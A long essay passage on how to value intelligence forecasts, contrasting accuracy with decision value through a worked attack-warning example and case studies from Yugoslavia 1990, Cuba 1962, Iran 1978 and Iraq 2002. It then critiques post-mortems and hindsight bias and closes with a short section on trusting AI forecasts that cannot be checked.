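Since the calculation doesn't use outcomes, an agency can do it before starting work. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff presents the calculation as a way to find the information that matters most to a client's decisions. If reinforcing costs 50, for example, the agency should look for evidence that could raise the probability in a warning above 50%. Evidence that could only move it from 40% to 45% wouldn't help this government.

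### When the better forecaster is worth less

Weather forecasters have long thought about this problem, since the same forecast goes to farmers, airlines and people planning picnics. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well it matches what the forecaster believes, quality is how well forecasts match what happens, and value is the benefit decision-makers get from using them. Murphy's quality is what intelligence scholars call accuracy.

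Value doesn't always rise with quality. Suppose a more selective agency covers the same 1,000 situations. It reports a 90% chance of attack in 50 of them, and 45 attacks follow. In the other 950 it reports 5.8%, and 55 attacks follow. Its average Brier score is 0.056, clearly better than the original agency's 0.0675. The table shows what each agency's reports are worth at different costs of reinforcing, when an attack on an unreinforced border costs 100.

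| Cost of reinforcing | Original agency | Selective agency | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

At a cost of 20, the government is better off with the agency that has the worse score, because that agency warns of 80 attacks instead of 45 and its extra false alarms cost little compared with the attacks it catches. At a cost of 30 or more, the false alarms are too expensive and the selective agency is worth more. Murphy noted that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if quality is reduced to a single measure.

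Blackwell's theorem identifies the cases where this can't happen. If one agency's reports are another's with random errors mixed in, nobody can do better with the garbled version, whatever is at stake for them, provided they know how each agency's reports relate to events. An agency that randomly replaces half its warnings with reassurances produces such garbled reports. But neither agency in the table is a garbled copy of the other, so no single ranking of them holds for every customer.

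Studies of forecasting can blur the distinction between accuracy and decision value. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost when forecasts were rounded, though their title refers to "the value of precision." Rounding 40% to 32.5% does no harm if the government acts on any probability above 20%, but if its threshold is 35%, the rounding would keep it from acting when it should.

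### The Yugoslavia estimate

The October 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia is a harder test of the concept, because nobody wrote down the costs and losses. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) uses interviews, oral histories and declassified documents to investigate why such an accurate warning changed so little.

The estimate was accurate partly because one official rejected its first draft. Marten van Heuven, the National Intelligence Council's officer for Europe, commissioned the estimate and visited Belgrade while an analyst was drafting it. The first draft concluded that the Yugoslavs would muddle through. Van Heuven didn't believe this and gave the job to someone else. The agencies unanimously supported the final version.

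*Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990) did contain mistakes. It predicted that Albanians in Kosovo would stage a long armed uprising and called a full-scale war between the republics unlikely. The uprising didn't come at that point, so Serbia had more forces free to fight elsewhere, and the country slid into civil war faster than the analysts expected. They also said little about Bosnia. Still, an official who believed the estimate would have had a much better idea of what was coming than one who didn't.

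Treverton and Miles found evidence that officials saw nothing useful to do, that they were busy, and that they didn't believe the estimate. These explanations have very different implications for the estimate's value.

If the United States could do nothing to improve matters, the estimate was worth nothing to it, just as the attack warning is worth nothing when reinforcing costs 50. David Gompert, who handled Europe on the National Security Council staff, said the estimate confirmed what he already knew without offering "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible". James Dobbins, then acting head of the State Department's European bureau, wanted it to identify pressure points and said that without them "you might as well send it straight to the outbox".

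But the estimate was pessimistic only about the chances of preserving Yugoslav unity. Robert Hutchings, Gompert's colleague on the council staff, wanted a second step that accepted the breakup and presented scenarios for managing it. This would have been a form of opportunity analysis. Van Heuven replied that the estimate would probably not have been unanimous with this addition, and that its purpose wasn't to judge the administration's policy.

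Washington had at least some choices. American diplomats had warned European governments about Yugoslavia earlier in 1990, but the Europeans dismissed the warnings and urged Washington to wait until after Serbia's elections in December. Council staff reluctantly agreed, which Hutchings later called a mistake. In December 1991 Germany recognized Croatia's independence before other governments had decided how to respond. A year's notice might have given Washington time to seek a common position with Germany, though we can't know whether that would have reduced the killing.

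If officials were inattentive, the estimate had value but they failed to use it. Besides the Soviet Union, they had to deal with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that August. Dennis Ross, who ran policy planning at the State Department, found it very hard to interest Secretary of State James Baker in Yugoslavia. Dobbins recalled that a crisis still a year away would have seemed like something to deal with later.

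However, Treverton and Miles concluded that the estimate did get officials' attention. Officials gave it little time, which may have been reasonable, because any hour spent on Yugoslavia was taken from preparing for a war in the Gulf. Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, never thought Yugoslavia important enough to justify using American forces. An official who shared that view would have ignored the estimate because no available action seemed worthwhile, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

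Disbelief works differently. Suppose the defense minister in the attack-warning case thinks the agency exaggerates, so he gives its 40% estimate a quarter of the weight and his own 10% estimate the rest. He ends up at 17.5%, just below the threshold, and takes no action at the border. The report has value, but he would have to trust the agency more to benefit from it.

Van Heuven said that senior officials dismissed the estimate as overblown, and Cheney remembered reacting to the prospect of a breakup with "my god, we can't have Yugoslavia come apart". Treverton and Miles suggest that expertise made Scowcroft and Eagleburger especially resistant, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Eagleburger had visited Yugoslavia in February 1990 and come back with a grim assessment, which prompted the warnings to Europe. Robert Gates, who also knew the region well, said that he, Scowcroft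 and Eagleburger were cautious because they saw almost no potential for solving the conflict. They could therefore have believed the estimate and still not acted.

The best explanation for inaction at the top therefore seems to be that officials believed nothing would work. But many of these accounts date from 2014, long after the wars, when it was convenient to remember having been helpless. Some officials just below the top had wanted very active steps to prevent the breakup but couldn't persuade their superiors. We don't know how much the estimate could have helped in managing the breakup, because the government never seriously examined what it could do.

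### What makes real reports hard to value

#### Disputed stakes

The attack-warning case assumes a loss of 100, but real governments have to put a figure on deaths, lost territory and damaged alliances, and people disagree about all of these. Suppose reinforcing still costs 20. A critic who puts the loss from an attack at 50 will value the agency's reports at zero. Someone who puts it at 200 will value each report at 12. Someone who puts it at 1,000 will again value the reports at zero, because the government should then reinforce whatever the agency says.

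Deciding whether to reinforce requires less precise figures than valuing the reports. Reinforcing at 40% and sitting still at 2.5% is right whenever the cost of reinforcing is between 2.5% and 40% of the loss it prevents. A government confident that the cost is in that range can use the reports well even though it can't say what they are worth.

#### Timing

In Statecraft's *How to Be a Good Intelligence Analyst*, the anthropologist Rob Johnston, who started the CIA's lessons-learned program, says a policymaker can't do anything about a warning that a country will probably blow up in ten years. He says 24 hours' notice is too late, and considers two to three weeks ideal. He would like officials to ask for three ways events might develop over that period and the signs that would point to each, but many don't know to ask.

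Two or three weeks' warning can't be right for every decision. Building an alliance takes longer, and a pilot may need to know within minutes. The warning time needed depends on how long the customer's action takes. If moving troops to the border takes three weeks, even a certain warning the day before an attack comes too late for the government to move them.

Waiting can still be better, because later reports are usually more accurate. Suppose that by waiting, the agency could identify every coming attack with certainty, but half its warnings would arrive too late. Over 1,000 situations, the government would lose 5,000 in the 50 attacks it couldn't prepare for and spend 1,000 on reinforcing before the other 50. The total of 6,000 is the same as with the early, uncertain reports, so waiting would be better if fewer than half the warnings came too late.

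#### Several customers

One estimate usually goes to many people, each with their own threshold. In 1990 the White House wanted Yugoslavia to stay together, while senators led by Bob Dole cared more about punishing Serbia for its treatment of Albanians in Kosovo. The estimate could be valuable to one and useless to the other. Its biggest mistake was about Kosovo, the subject that mattered most to Dole.

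An agency could try to add up a report's value to every customer, but someone would have to decide how much each customer's aims count. The agency can avoid part of the problem by reporting probabilities, which let the army and a border town each apply their own threshold for acting.

#### People who react

Blackwell's and Howard's calculations assume that forecasting an event doesn't change it, as is true of the weather. But a hostile neighbor may learn how the agency detects its plans. Suppose it hides the signs before half of the 80 attacks that the agency would have caught. The agency now issues 160 warnings instead of 200, and 60 attacks come without warning. The government's average loss rises from 6 to 9.2, and the value of the reports falls from 4 to 0.8.

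Reports can even do harm if the government doesn't notice that the neighbor has adapted. If reinforcing the border meant a loss of only 5, a government without an agency would keep it reinforced all the time and lose an average of 5. A government that trusted the agency's old record would stand down after each reassuring report and would now lose an average of 6.8.

Friendly governments also react to estimates. The Yugoslavia estimate leaked to the New York Times within weeks. Warren Zimmermann, the US ambassador in Belgrade, feared that by making the breakup seem inevitable, it would discourage American efforts to stop it and so make the breakup more likely. If he was right, the estimate made its own forecast more accurate while making the outcome worse for the United States.

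#### The missing comparison

Even if everyone agreed on the stakes, measuring the value of a real report would require knowing what the customer would have done without it. The attack-warning calculation assumes that a government with no report takes no action. If its generals had reached the same probabilities on their own, the agency's reports would add no value.

The White House may have been close to that position on Yugoslavia. Josip Glaurdić, who has studied the intelligence reporting from those years, says the White House already had extensive, detailed information about events there. Several officials told Treverton and Miles that the estimate had contained nothing new. But by late 1991 events had confirmed so much of the estimate that it would have seemed obvious to anyone. One intelligence official remembered that it had contradicted the State Department, which then expected Yugoslavia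 to survive and become a democracy under American guidance.

It can also be hard to tell how much intelligence contributed to a success. Libya's agreement to give up its unconventional weapons looked like a victory for diplomacy, and according to John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA whom Riehle quotes, it followed six months of intensive intelligence work. That work may have been essential, or Muammar Gaddafi may have been ready to make a deal without it.

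An agency could get some evidence by asking customers to write down their plans before they read a report and again afterward. It would have to do this for many reports, because an agency can be useful even if most of its reports don't change a decision. In the attack-warning case, four-fifths of the reports leave the government's choice unchanged. The answers would show only whether the reports influenced customers. To estimate the reports' value, the agency would still need to know how likely each outcome was and how much loss it would cause.

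### Valuing surveillance aircraft

Most applied work on the value of intelligence has concerned collection rather than finished analysis, since commanders compete for a limited number of expensive aircraft. The US Air Force asked RAND how much its Predator and Reaper drones contributed to operations in the Middle East. Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence*, found that the Air Force had no consistent way to answer such questions, so they designed one.

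Commanders don't buy surveillance, so it has no market price. Their requests aren't a good guide to its value either, because units asked for more after both good and bad surveillance, according to Tingstad and colleagues. Air Force offices mostly recorded effort, such as hours flown. A region with many flights could therefore look well supplied even if a faulty sensor kept them from collecting anything useful.

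Hill's *Assessing ISR* (2017) opens with the management writer Charles Handy's description of how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured the Vietnam War. Hill uses it to warn against starting with whatever is easy to measure and ending up assuming that nothing else exists.

RAND's method starts with the question "value for what?", because the right evidence depends on the decision. A general choosing how many drones to buy needs different evidence from an officer deciding whether to divert one this afternoon. The analyst then asks whether the information was relevant to the commander and whether the commander could make a decision with it. The analyst compares the answers with the aircraft, sensors and people that the missions used.

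Tingstad and colleagues suggest measuring the benefits with indicators such as the number of objects the crews positively identified, or the ratio of friendly attacks on the enemy to enemy attacks on friendly forces. These indicators are signs of useful work, but they don't measure decision value. A drone crew could identify fifty vehicles without affecting any order, and the ratio could improve because the enemy had left the area for unrelated reasons.

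They also point out that surveillance can be valuable when it stops a commander from acting, for example by revealing civilians in a building he was about to strike. The slide presentations that Air Force offices used to record benefits tended to leave out such cases, as would an indicator that counted only strikes.

RAND's simulations came closer to measuring value. In one set, a force used one, two or three drones to watch a compound in clear or cloudy weather before a possible strike on a wanted individual. The researchers tracked how accurately the drones located him and accounted for civilians, how the strikes turned out, how many opportunities the force missed and how long it took to strike. A simulation can provide the missing comparison because researchers can rerun the same mission with one drone fewer. They also know where everyone in the simulation really is, so they can tell whether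 holding fire was correct.

To turn those results into a value, someone would still have to decide how many missed opportunities they would accept to avoid killing one civilian. The results also depend on how well the model represents real operations, including an enemy who knows that drones are watching.

Other RAND projects use similar substitutes. *Measuring Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Effectiveness at the United States Central Command* uses measures of performance and effectiveness to assess how well surveillance meets a command's needs. *A Method for Measuring the Value of Scout / Reconnaissance* compares scouting systems by how well ground forces using them perform in simulated combat. That is a better test than counting what the scouts saw, since it includes what commanders did with the information. But the researchers built the model from the judgments of intelligence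 and operations officers, and it applies only to heavy divisions.

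## Post-mortems: judging analysis after a failure, from Iran 1978 to Iraq

A Brier score can show that an agency forecast badly, but not why. After a serious failure, governments often look for the reason in a post-mortem, a detailed inquiry into how the analysts reached their judgment. Investigators reconstruct what evidence the analysts had, when it arrived, what they assumed and what their managers rewarded. They may find that nobody wrote a paper on the most important question, a gap that scoring or grading the existing papers would not reveal.

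But the investigators know how the story ended, and that makes it hard for them to judge the work fairly.

### How knowing the outcome misleads

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning what happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People rated the ending they were given as more likely than people who were given no ending did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

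Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the person deciding couldn't have known the result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people gave a decision to operate a higher rating if the patient lived than if the patient died, even when all other details were the same.

Suppose the agency in the attack-warning case reports a 2.5% chance of attack and the neighbor then attacks. A reviewer with hindsight bias may think the evidence obviously pointed to 30%. A reviewer with outcome bias may agree that 2.5% was right on the evidence but still rate the analysts poorly.

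Outcomes are still some evidence of the quality of the work. Suppose careful analysts wrote half of the agency's 800 reassuring reports and careless ones wrote the rest. Attacks follow 1% of the careful reports and 4% of the careless ones, so 16 of the 20 missed attacks follow careless work. After a surprise attack, someone who hasn't seen the file should think carelessness quite likely. But once a reviewer has read the file and can see how careful the analysts were, the attack is no further evidence about their care. The other 384 careless reports are followed by quarters without an attack, and nobody investigates them.

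Investigators who study only failures can also mistake a routine practice for a cause. Suppose they find that analysts had dismissed an alarming report from an informant in 18 of the 20 missed attacks. If the analysts also dismissed such reports in 702 of the 780 quiet cases, they did so 90% of the time whether or not an attack followed, so dismissing the reports doesn't explain the misses. Investigators who never study the agency's 120 false alarms may also conclude that it should warn more often, when it already warns too much for some customers.

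The political scientist Robert Jervis, who investigated intelligence failures for the CIA, made a similar point about Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) argues that if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too certain or had trusted their sources too much.

### The Cuba estimate

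Sherman Kent's defense of the September 1962 estimate on Cuba is the standard argument that analysts can reason well and still be wrong. Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba had risen steeply, and on September 19 the agencies concluded in a Special NIE that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from the United States. They recognized that the Soviets could gain considerable military advantage by putting medium-range missiles on the island, but thought this would be incompatible with Soviet practice. On October 14 an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

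Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, reviewed what his analysts had known. Over six months, people on the ground had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought at most three of these should have made analysts stop and think, and none of the three had arrived by September 19. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong.

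Without direct evidence, the analysts had to work out what Moscow was likely to do. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed those leaders understood how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Sending missiles there would have been a terrible gamble. Kent explained the error by saying that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He found some vindication in what followed, since Washington reacted much as his analysts had expected and the Soviets realized they had misjudged it.

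Kent also explained why he hadn't simply warned of the worst case. An analyst who predicts every terrible thing an enemy could do is safe from congressional investigators, but customers will either stop listening or become frightened and choose a bad policy.

Kent's defense is persuasive about the evidence but weaker about the assumptions. Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, found no sign in Kent's account that anyone had tested the belief that Moscow understood American anger over Cuba. If someone had, Washington might have told the Soviets plainly how it felt. Khrushchev also expected that the United States wouldn't dare to act once the missiles were operational, so the danger that was supposed to deter him looked manageable. The analysts could have listed their assumption in September without knowing what would happen in October, so this criticism doesn't depend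 on hindsight.

Kent's explanation also excuses too much. Agencies could call almost any surprising move by an adversary a mistake, and then almost no wrong forecast would count against them.

One senior official, CIA director John McCone, got the answer right. He told a National Security Council group on August 10 that he expected missiles. He may have reasoned better than Kent's analysts, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of that.

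Official reviewers also disagreed about the estimate. In November 1962 the president's board of outside intelligence advisers asked McCone to examine how the agencies had performed. His review was mostly positive, and one board member called his praise for the CIA a "snow job". The board's own report criticized the agencies' work before the October photographs and praised their work afterward. Outcome bias could explain why the board's ratings improved when the results did, but the agencies may also have done better once they had clear pictures.

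### Iran and beliefs that evidence couldn't refute

In November 1978, as the Shah was losing control of Iran, President Carter wrote to his senior advisers to complain about the quality of the intelligence he was getting. *Policy Perception and Misperception* argues that blaming the agencies alone was too simple. In spring 1979, Jervis and John Devlin examined how the CIA's analysts had performed. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Jervis wrote most of their 186-page study.

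Devlin and Jervis (1979) began *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* by asking what "failure" meant. The analysts clearly had not foreseen the course of events, and they had missed signs of serious trouble that were available by the summer of 1978. It was much harder to say whether the analysts had read the evidence less well than customers could reasonably expect, and Devlin and Jervis gave no simple answer.

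They concluded that the analysts' main problem was their belief, held since before the crisis, that the Shah was strong and his opponents weak and divided. In November 1977 a CIA weekly had given him "an excellent chance to rule into the next decade". Most people outside the agency agreed, and few observers could imagine an unarmed crowd overthrowing one of the world's most powerful monarchs.

Two other beliefs supported this one. Analysts expected the Shah to use force if the unrest became serious, and they expected the opposition to split. Almost nothing short of a crisis that shook the regime could cast doubt on either belief, since the Shah might let one demonstration pass and still crush the next, and a united opposition might still split later. The Shah's restraint even made the protests look less serious, because analysts assumed he would have acted if they were dangerous.

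If the Shah was about equally likely to hold back early whether or not he would eventually use force, then by Bayes' theorem his early restraint should hardly have changed the analysts' estimate of the odds. Their belief that he would eventually use force might still have been true, but Devlin and Jervis argued that the analysts should have been less confident in it and warned customers that evidence against it probably wouldn't arrive until the situation was extremely serious.

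The analysts could have found other evidence that the Shah might not crack down. He had wavered throughout 1978, had said that his commitment to liberalization ruled out extensive repression, and was under American pressure to use as little force as possible. In May the American ambassador found him tired and almost listless. CIA publications began mentioning his mood in late August, but they never assessed what it might mean for his supporters or his enemies. The agency produced no paper focused on whether he would crack down or whether his opponents could overthrow him.

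Devlin and Jervis blamed much of this on the way the CIA produced analysis. Its daily publication ran mostly short items tied to the latest reports. A crackdown would have been news, but another day without one gave analysts no reason to reconsider their beliefs. Political and economic analysts seldom discussed Iran thoroughly, and very few people worked on the country. An NIE was in preparation, but its drafters mostly "stapled together" their sections without challenging one another's ideas. By the time a shorter draft was ready in late October, events had made it out of date.

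The analysts also misunderstood the religious opposition. They thought Ayatollah Khomeini attracted people mainly because he rejected modernization, and they overlooked his appeals to nationalism and to the poor. They made these mistakes partly because they lacked information. The CIA did not know what Khomeini was saying on the recordings that circulated inside Iran.

Devlin and Jervis were unusually careful about hindsight. They noted that a reviewer can read the whole file in a sensible order, whereas the analysts had received it in fragments and had to write to deadlines. They thought that even with better methods, the analysts probably wouldn't have seen extreme danger much before September. They also didn't treat people who had doubted the Shah as better analysts, because they suspected that many of them had wrongly expected his fall before. They credited the CIA's analysts with correctly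 judging that the army would stay loyal until very late and with not exaggerating the communist party's importance.

One CIA official complained that the study mainly critiqued documents and revealed little about how the system had worked in practice. The study also didn't investigate how American policy had affected events or intelligence. *The View from Somewhere* contends that this was the central problem. It argues that American policy had unintentionally contributed to the Shah's feeble response, and that analysts who considered that policy could have warned Washington while it still had leverage. If so, this would be a damaging example of the three-mile limit that Willmoore Kendall had complained about.

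Later research supports part of the 1979 account. In *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) used computers to analyze large numbers of diplomatic cables. They found that American officials in Iran reported the protests but did not at first stress how serious they were. Analysts in Washington who relied on those cables would have had little reason to abandon their view of the Shah.

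### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 an NIE concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, searchers found no active weapons programs. The failure led to several official inquiries, three of them especially influential.

About a dozen staff worked on the Senate intelligence committee's inquiry for a year. They interviewed more than 200 witnesses, and the committee unanimously approved their 511-page report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. President Bush appointed a separate commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. He hoped to head off a congressional panel, according to AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led Britain's review.

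| | Senate committee, July 2004 | Robb–Silberman commission, March 2005 | Butler review, July 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Analysts overstated the evidence, fell into "group think" and built new judgments on old ones without carrying over the doubts | Analysts were too attached to their assumptions and never considered that Iraq had ended its programs | Readers thought "likely" and "probable" meant different things, but analysts used them interchangeably |
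| Sources | Agencies collected too little and didn't share enough of it | The case on biological weapons relied heavily on one bad source, known as Curveball | Later checks cast doubt on many of Britain's human sources |
| Political pressure | No evidence that officials pressured analysts to change their judgments | Pressure changed no judgments, but the climate discouraged doubt | No deliberate distortion, but the government's public dossier pushed the evidence to its limits |

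The Carnegie Endowment (2004) observed that both the Senate and Butler reports blamed analysts and the system rather than political leaders. The inquiries' terms of reference partly explain this. The Robb–Silberman commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee left that question to a second report, which it didn't release until June 2008. The committee's leaders already disagreed in 2004. PBS (2004) reported that the Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, described "a global intelligence failure", while his Democratic counterpart, Jay Rockefeller, also questioned how the administration had used the faulty information.

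#### What better tradecraft would have changed

The inquiries found real mistakes, but Jervis (2010) argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that they often assumed the reasoning was bad because the answer was wrong. He asks whether anyone would have written the same inquiry reports if searchers had found the weapons in Iraq. He faults the Senate report most because it almost always equated reasonable inferences with those that proved correct.

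He also rejects its diagnosis of "group think" in the strict psychological sense, in which members of a small, close group suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Many people worked on Iraq, some alone and others in large, changing groups, and they argued fiercely over Iraq's drones and over whether some aluminum tubes were for nuclear work. They did agree that Iraq had weapons programs, but people often agree because the evidence is good. Jervis suspects that agreement is just as common when agencies are right, but studying only failures can't test this.

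In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. The evidence would have been good enough to win a civil lawsuit against Saddam Hussein but not to convict him of a crime. Even the State Department's intelligence bureau, which many people praised for its dissent, said only that the evidence didn't establish that he was rebuilding the nuclear program, without ruling it out.

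One of the analysts' errors, overestimating how many independent sources they had, shows how this could be true. Suppose the odds that a country has a weapons program are even at first, and three reports arrive, each twice as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three come from the same informant and count as one report, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. An analyst who caught the mistake would be much less confident but would still think the program probably existed.

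Jervis's argument is less convincing for the months just before the war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no such weapons. If finding nothing is three times as probable when there is no program as when there is one, the odds of a program in the example fall from 2 to 1 in favor to 3 to 2 against, or a 40% probability. The inspectors might have missed hidden sites, so the real effect could have been smaller. But the agencies did not reassess their judgment, which the Butler review called "odd". Jervis agrees, and suspects that analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully once they realized that war was coming.

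#### How much political pressure mattered

When the only American intelligence official who had met Curveball raised doubts about him, the deputy head of the CIA's Iraq task force replied in a message that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". Marcoci and colleagues note, however, that the deputy head also agreed to pass on a sentence or two of warning.

Interviews may not reveal such pressure. A Senate investigator told Richard Kerr, who led a review for the CIA, that the staff couldn't find any analysts who said they had been pushed. "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you," Kerr answered.

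Jervis therefore relies on comparisons. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought Iraq had active weapons programs. American analysts resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, and they warned that occupying Iraq would be difficult. The State Department and Air Force intelligence offices dissented on some of the weapons judgments, although their departments were closely involved in policy. The analysis of the aluminum tubes had gone wrong by the spring of 2001, before officials put much pressure on the agencies.

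These comparisons make it unlikely that the White House dictated the conclusion, but they don't show that pressure did little harm. Foreign services may have relied on some of the same bad sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Rovner (2012) blames the flawed estimates on a complete collapse in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes how politicized estimates become unusually certain, and how agencies then become reluctant to revisit them. Jervis counts both among the main faults in the work on Iraq, and he accepts that pressure encouraged the excessive certainty and probably discouraged a reassessment.

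The disagreement is therefore partly about which error mattered most. Political pressure explains little of why analysts believed the weapons existed, but it may explain a good deal of why they were so sure and stayed sure after the inspections.

Greater doubt might not have prevented the war. Jervis thinks that once Bush had moved toward it in the winter of 2001–02, new information wouldn't have stopped him, though it might have cost him political support. In *Uncertainty and WMD*, written soon after the Senate report, Levi (2004) argues that even perfect analysis wouldn't have made the decision obvious. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that officials had listened to the agencies about weapons, where the analysis was wrong, but paid little attention to their more accurate work on Iraqi politics.

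### Whether failures are inevitable

In 1978 Richard Betts argued that no reform of analysis could end intelligence failures. In the best-known cases, he wrote, the most crucial mistakes seldom came from collectors or analysts and more often came from decision-makers, who were overworked and saw events through the policies they had already adopted. He thought new procedures could improve analysis slightly, but that believing they would prevent disasters was dangerous because it could make governments overconfident.

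The attack-warning case supports part of this argument. An agency whose reports of a 2.5% chance of attack are perfectly calibrated will still miss 20 attacks in 1,000 situations. Lowering its warning threshold after each miss would reduce missed attacks only by adding false alarms.

But the claim that some failures are inevitable can become an excuse. It doesn't show that a particular failure was inevitable, and an agency that missed 40 attacks could make the same defense as one that missed 20. Judging whether agencies are improving would require comparing the number of failures with the number of chances to fail, and Jervis thinks both would be difficult to determine. He sees no reason to believe that failures have become rarer.

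Betts's point about decision-makers is a better guide to what an inquiry should cover. Commissions that examine only the analysts will recommend changes to analysis. After Iraq, Congress required the standards that became ICD 203, but no similar standards govern how a president reads an estimate.

### Disputed inquiries

The argument over the 2016 US election shows how post-mortems can conflict even when they examine the same facts. In January 2017 the CIA, FBI and National Security Agency concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election. They also judged that he had aspired to help Donald Trump win, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the National Security Agency with moderate confidence.

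In 2018 the Republican majority on the House intelligence committee found that most of the assessment used proper tradecraft but the judgments about Putin's intentions did not. In 2020 the Senate intelligence committee, also led by Republicans, concluded with backing from both parties that the assessment was well supported. It saw no political pressure on the analysts and accepted the difference in confidence as an honest disagreement.

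The CIA's own review, released in July 2025, was closer to the House's position. Its reviewers found that the main authors had less than a week to write a draft, that agency heads were unusually involved, and that high confidence wasn't justified in the judgment that Russia wanted to help Trump. They also objected to including material from the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. They didn't overturn the conclusion that Russia had interfered, though the CIA director's public comments were harsher than the review.

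The dispute over tradecraft is therefore much narrower than the political argument about it. It mostly concerns one judgment about Putin's motives and how confident the agencies should have been in it. No later event has settled what he wanted, so hindsight is less of a problem here than in the Iraq inquiries. But everyone involved knew which verdict would help which party. A senior official who dislikes an old conclusion can order a review of it but not of similar work, so even accurate findings can give a misleading picture of an agency.

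Israel's inquiries into the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, raise the more familiar problem of agencies investigating themselves. In February 2025 the military reported that its leaders had believed Hamas was deterred and didn't want a major war. Military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault but considered it unrealistic. As in Iran, a long period of relative calm seemed to confirm the belief, though an enemy preparing a surprise would also have stayed quiet.

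The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, published its own findings the next month. It admitted serious failures but also blamed government policies, including the flow of Qatari money into Gaza. In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers judged some of the military's investigations inadequate. Many Israelis wanted a state commission, with members appointed by the president of the Supreme Court, but the government resisted one throughout 2025. The military could explain why its officers misread Hamas, but it wasn't in a position to judge the prime minister's part in the failure.

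### Making inquiries more trustworthy

The simplest improvement would be to study successes and false alarms as well as missed threats. Devlin and Jervis recommended this in 1979, because an inquiry can't tell whether a practice causes failures without checking how common it is when analysts are right. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had similarly reviewed its correct assessments along with its wrong ones in 1951. An agency could choose its cases at random each year, so that nobody could pick them after seeing how they turned out.

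Investigators could also withhold the outcome from some reviewers. In the attack-warning case, reviewers might receive 40 files, half from before attacks and half from before quarters without one, with everything after the report's date removed. They would grade the reasoning and estimate the probability of attack themselves. If their estimates were no higher for the files that preceded attacks, the evidence probably hadn't contained a warning that the analysts should have noticed. If the estimates for those files were much higher, the analysts had probably missed something.

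This only works if the files are complete. Someone who knows about the attack might include every alarming report and leave out hundreds of harmless ones. Reviewers need to see the same confusing mix the analysts saw, preferably in the order it arrived. Experts would also almost certainly recognize a famous case such as Iraq, so agencies would have to use less famous cases or get outside reviews before the outcome is known.

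Blinding can't prevent a government from choosing friendly investigators or forbidding them to examine its own decisions. To guard against this, an inquiry needs members whom the officials under investigation didn't choose, and it needs access to both the analysts' files and the policymakers' records. Publishing as much of the evidence as secrecy allows would also let outsiders check the conclusions. Jervis could challenge the Iraq inquiries largely because they had declassified so much of the material they relied on.

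## Judging AI by the forecasts that can be checked

Post-mortems depend on somebody eventually learning what happened. People now ask AI systems many questions whose correct answers may become known too late to help them, or never. An AI output is *unverifiable* if its users can't find out whether it is correct until it is too late to act on it, or can't find out at all.

This depends partly on what users can check. Few people could follow a 500-page proof written by an AI system, but they can still establish that it is correct if a computer program can check every step. In the attack-warning case, the government can't verify an AI system's estimate of a 40% chance of attack before deciding whether to reinforce the border, and a single quarter without an attack won't show whether 40% was right. If the system adds that the neighbor's leader is bluffing to win concessions, the government may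 never find out whether that is true.

One response is to look at how the system has done on other questions. The argument goes like this:

1. We can measure how accurate a system is on questions that resolve.
2. That record predicts how reliable the system is on questions that don't.
3. A good record therefore justifies trusting the system on both.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that accuracy on questions that can be checked carries over to those that can't. Checkable questions aren't a random sample of what officials ask. They mostly concern public events with a deadline, on subjects where somebody keeps records. The assumption still has some basis, since weighing conflicting reports and looking up how often similar things have happened should help with either kind of question. We make the same inference about a doctor whose diagnoses later tests have usually confirmed.

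### Where AI forecasting stands

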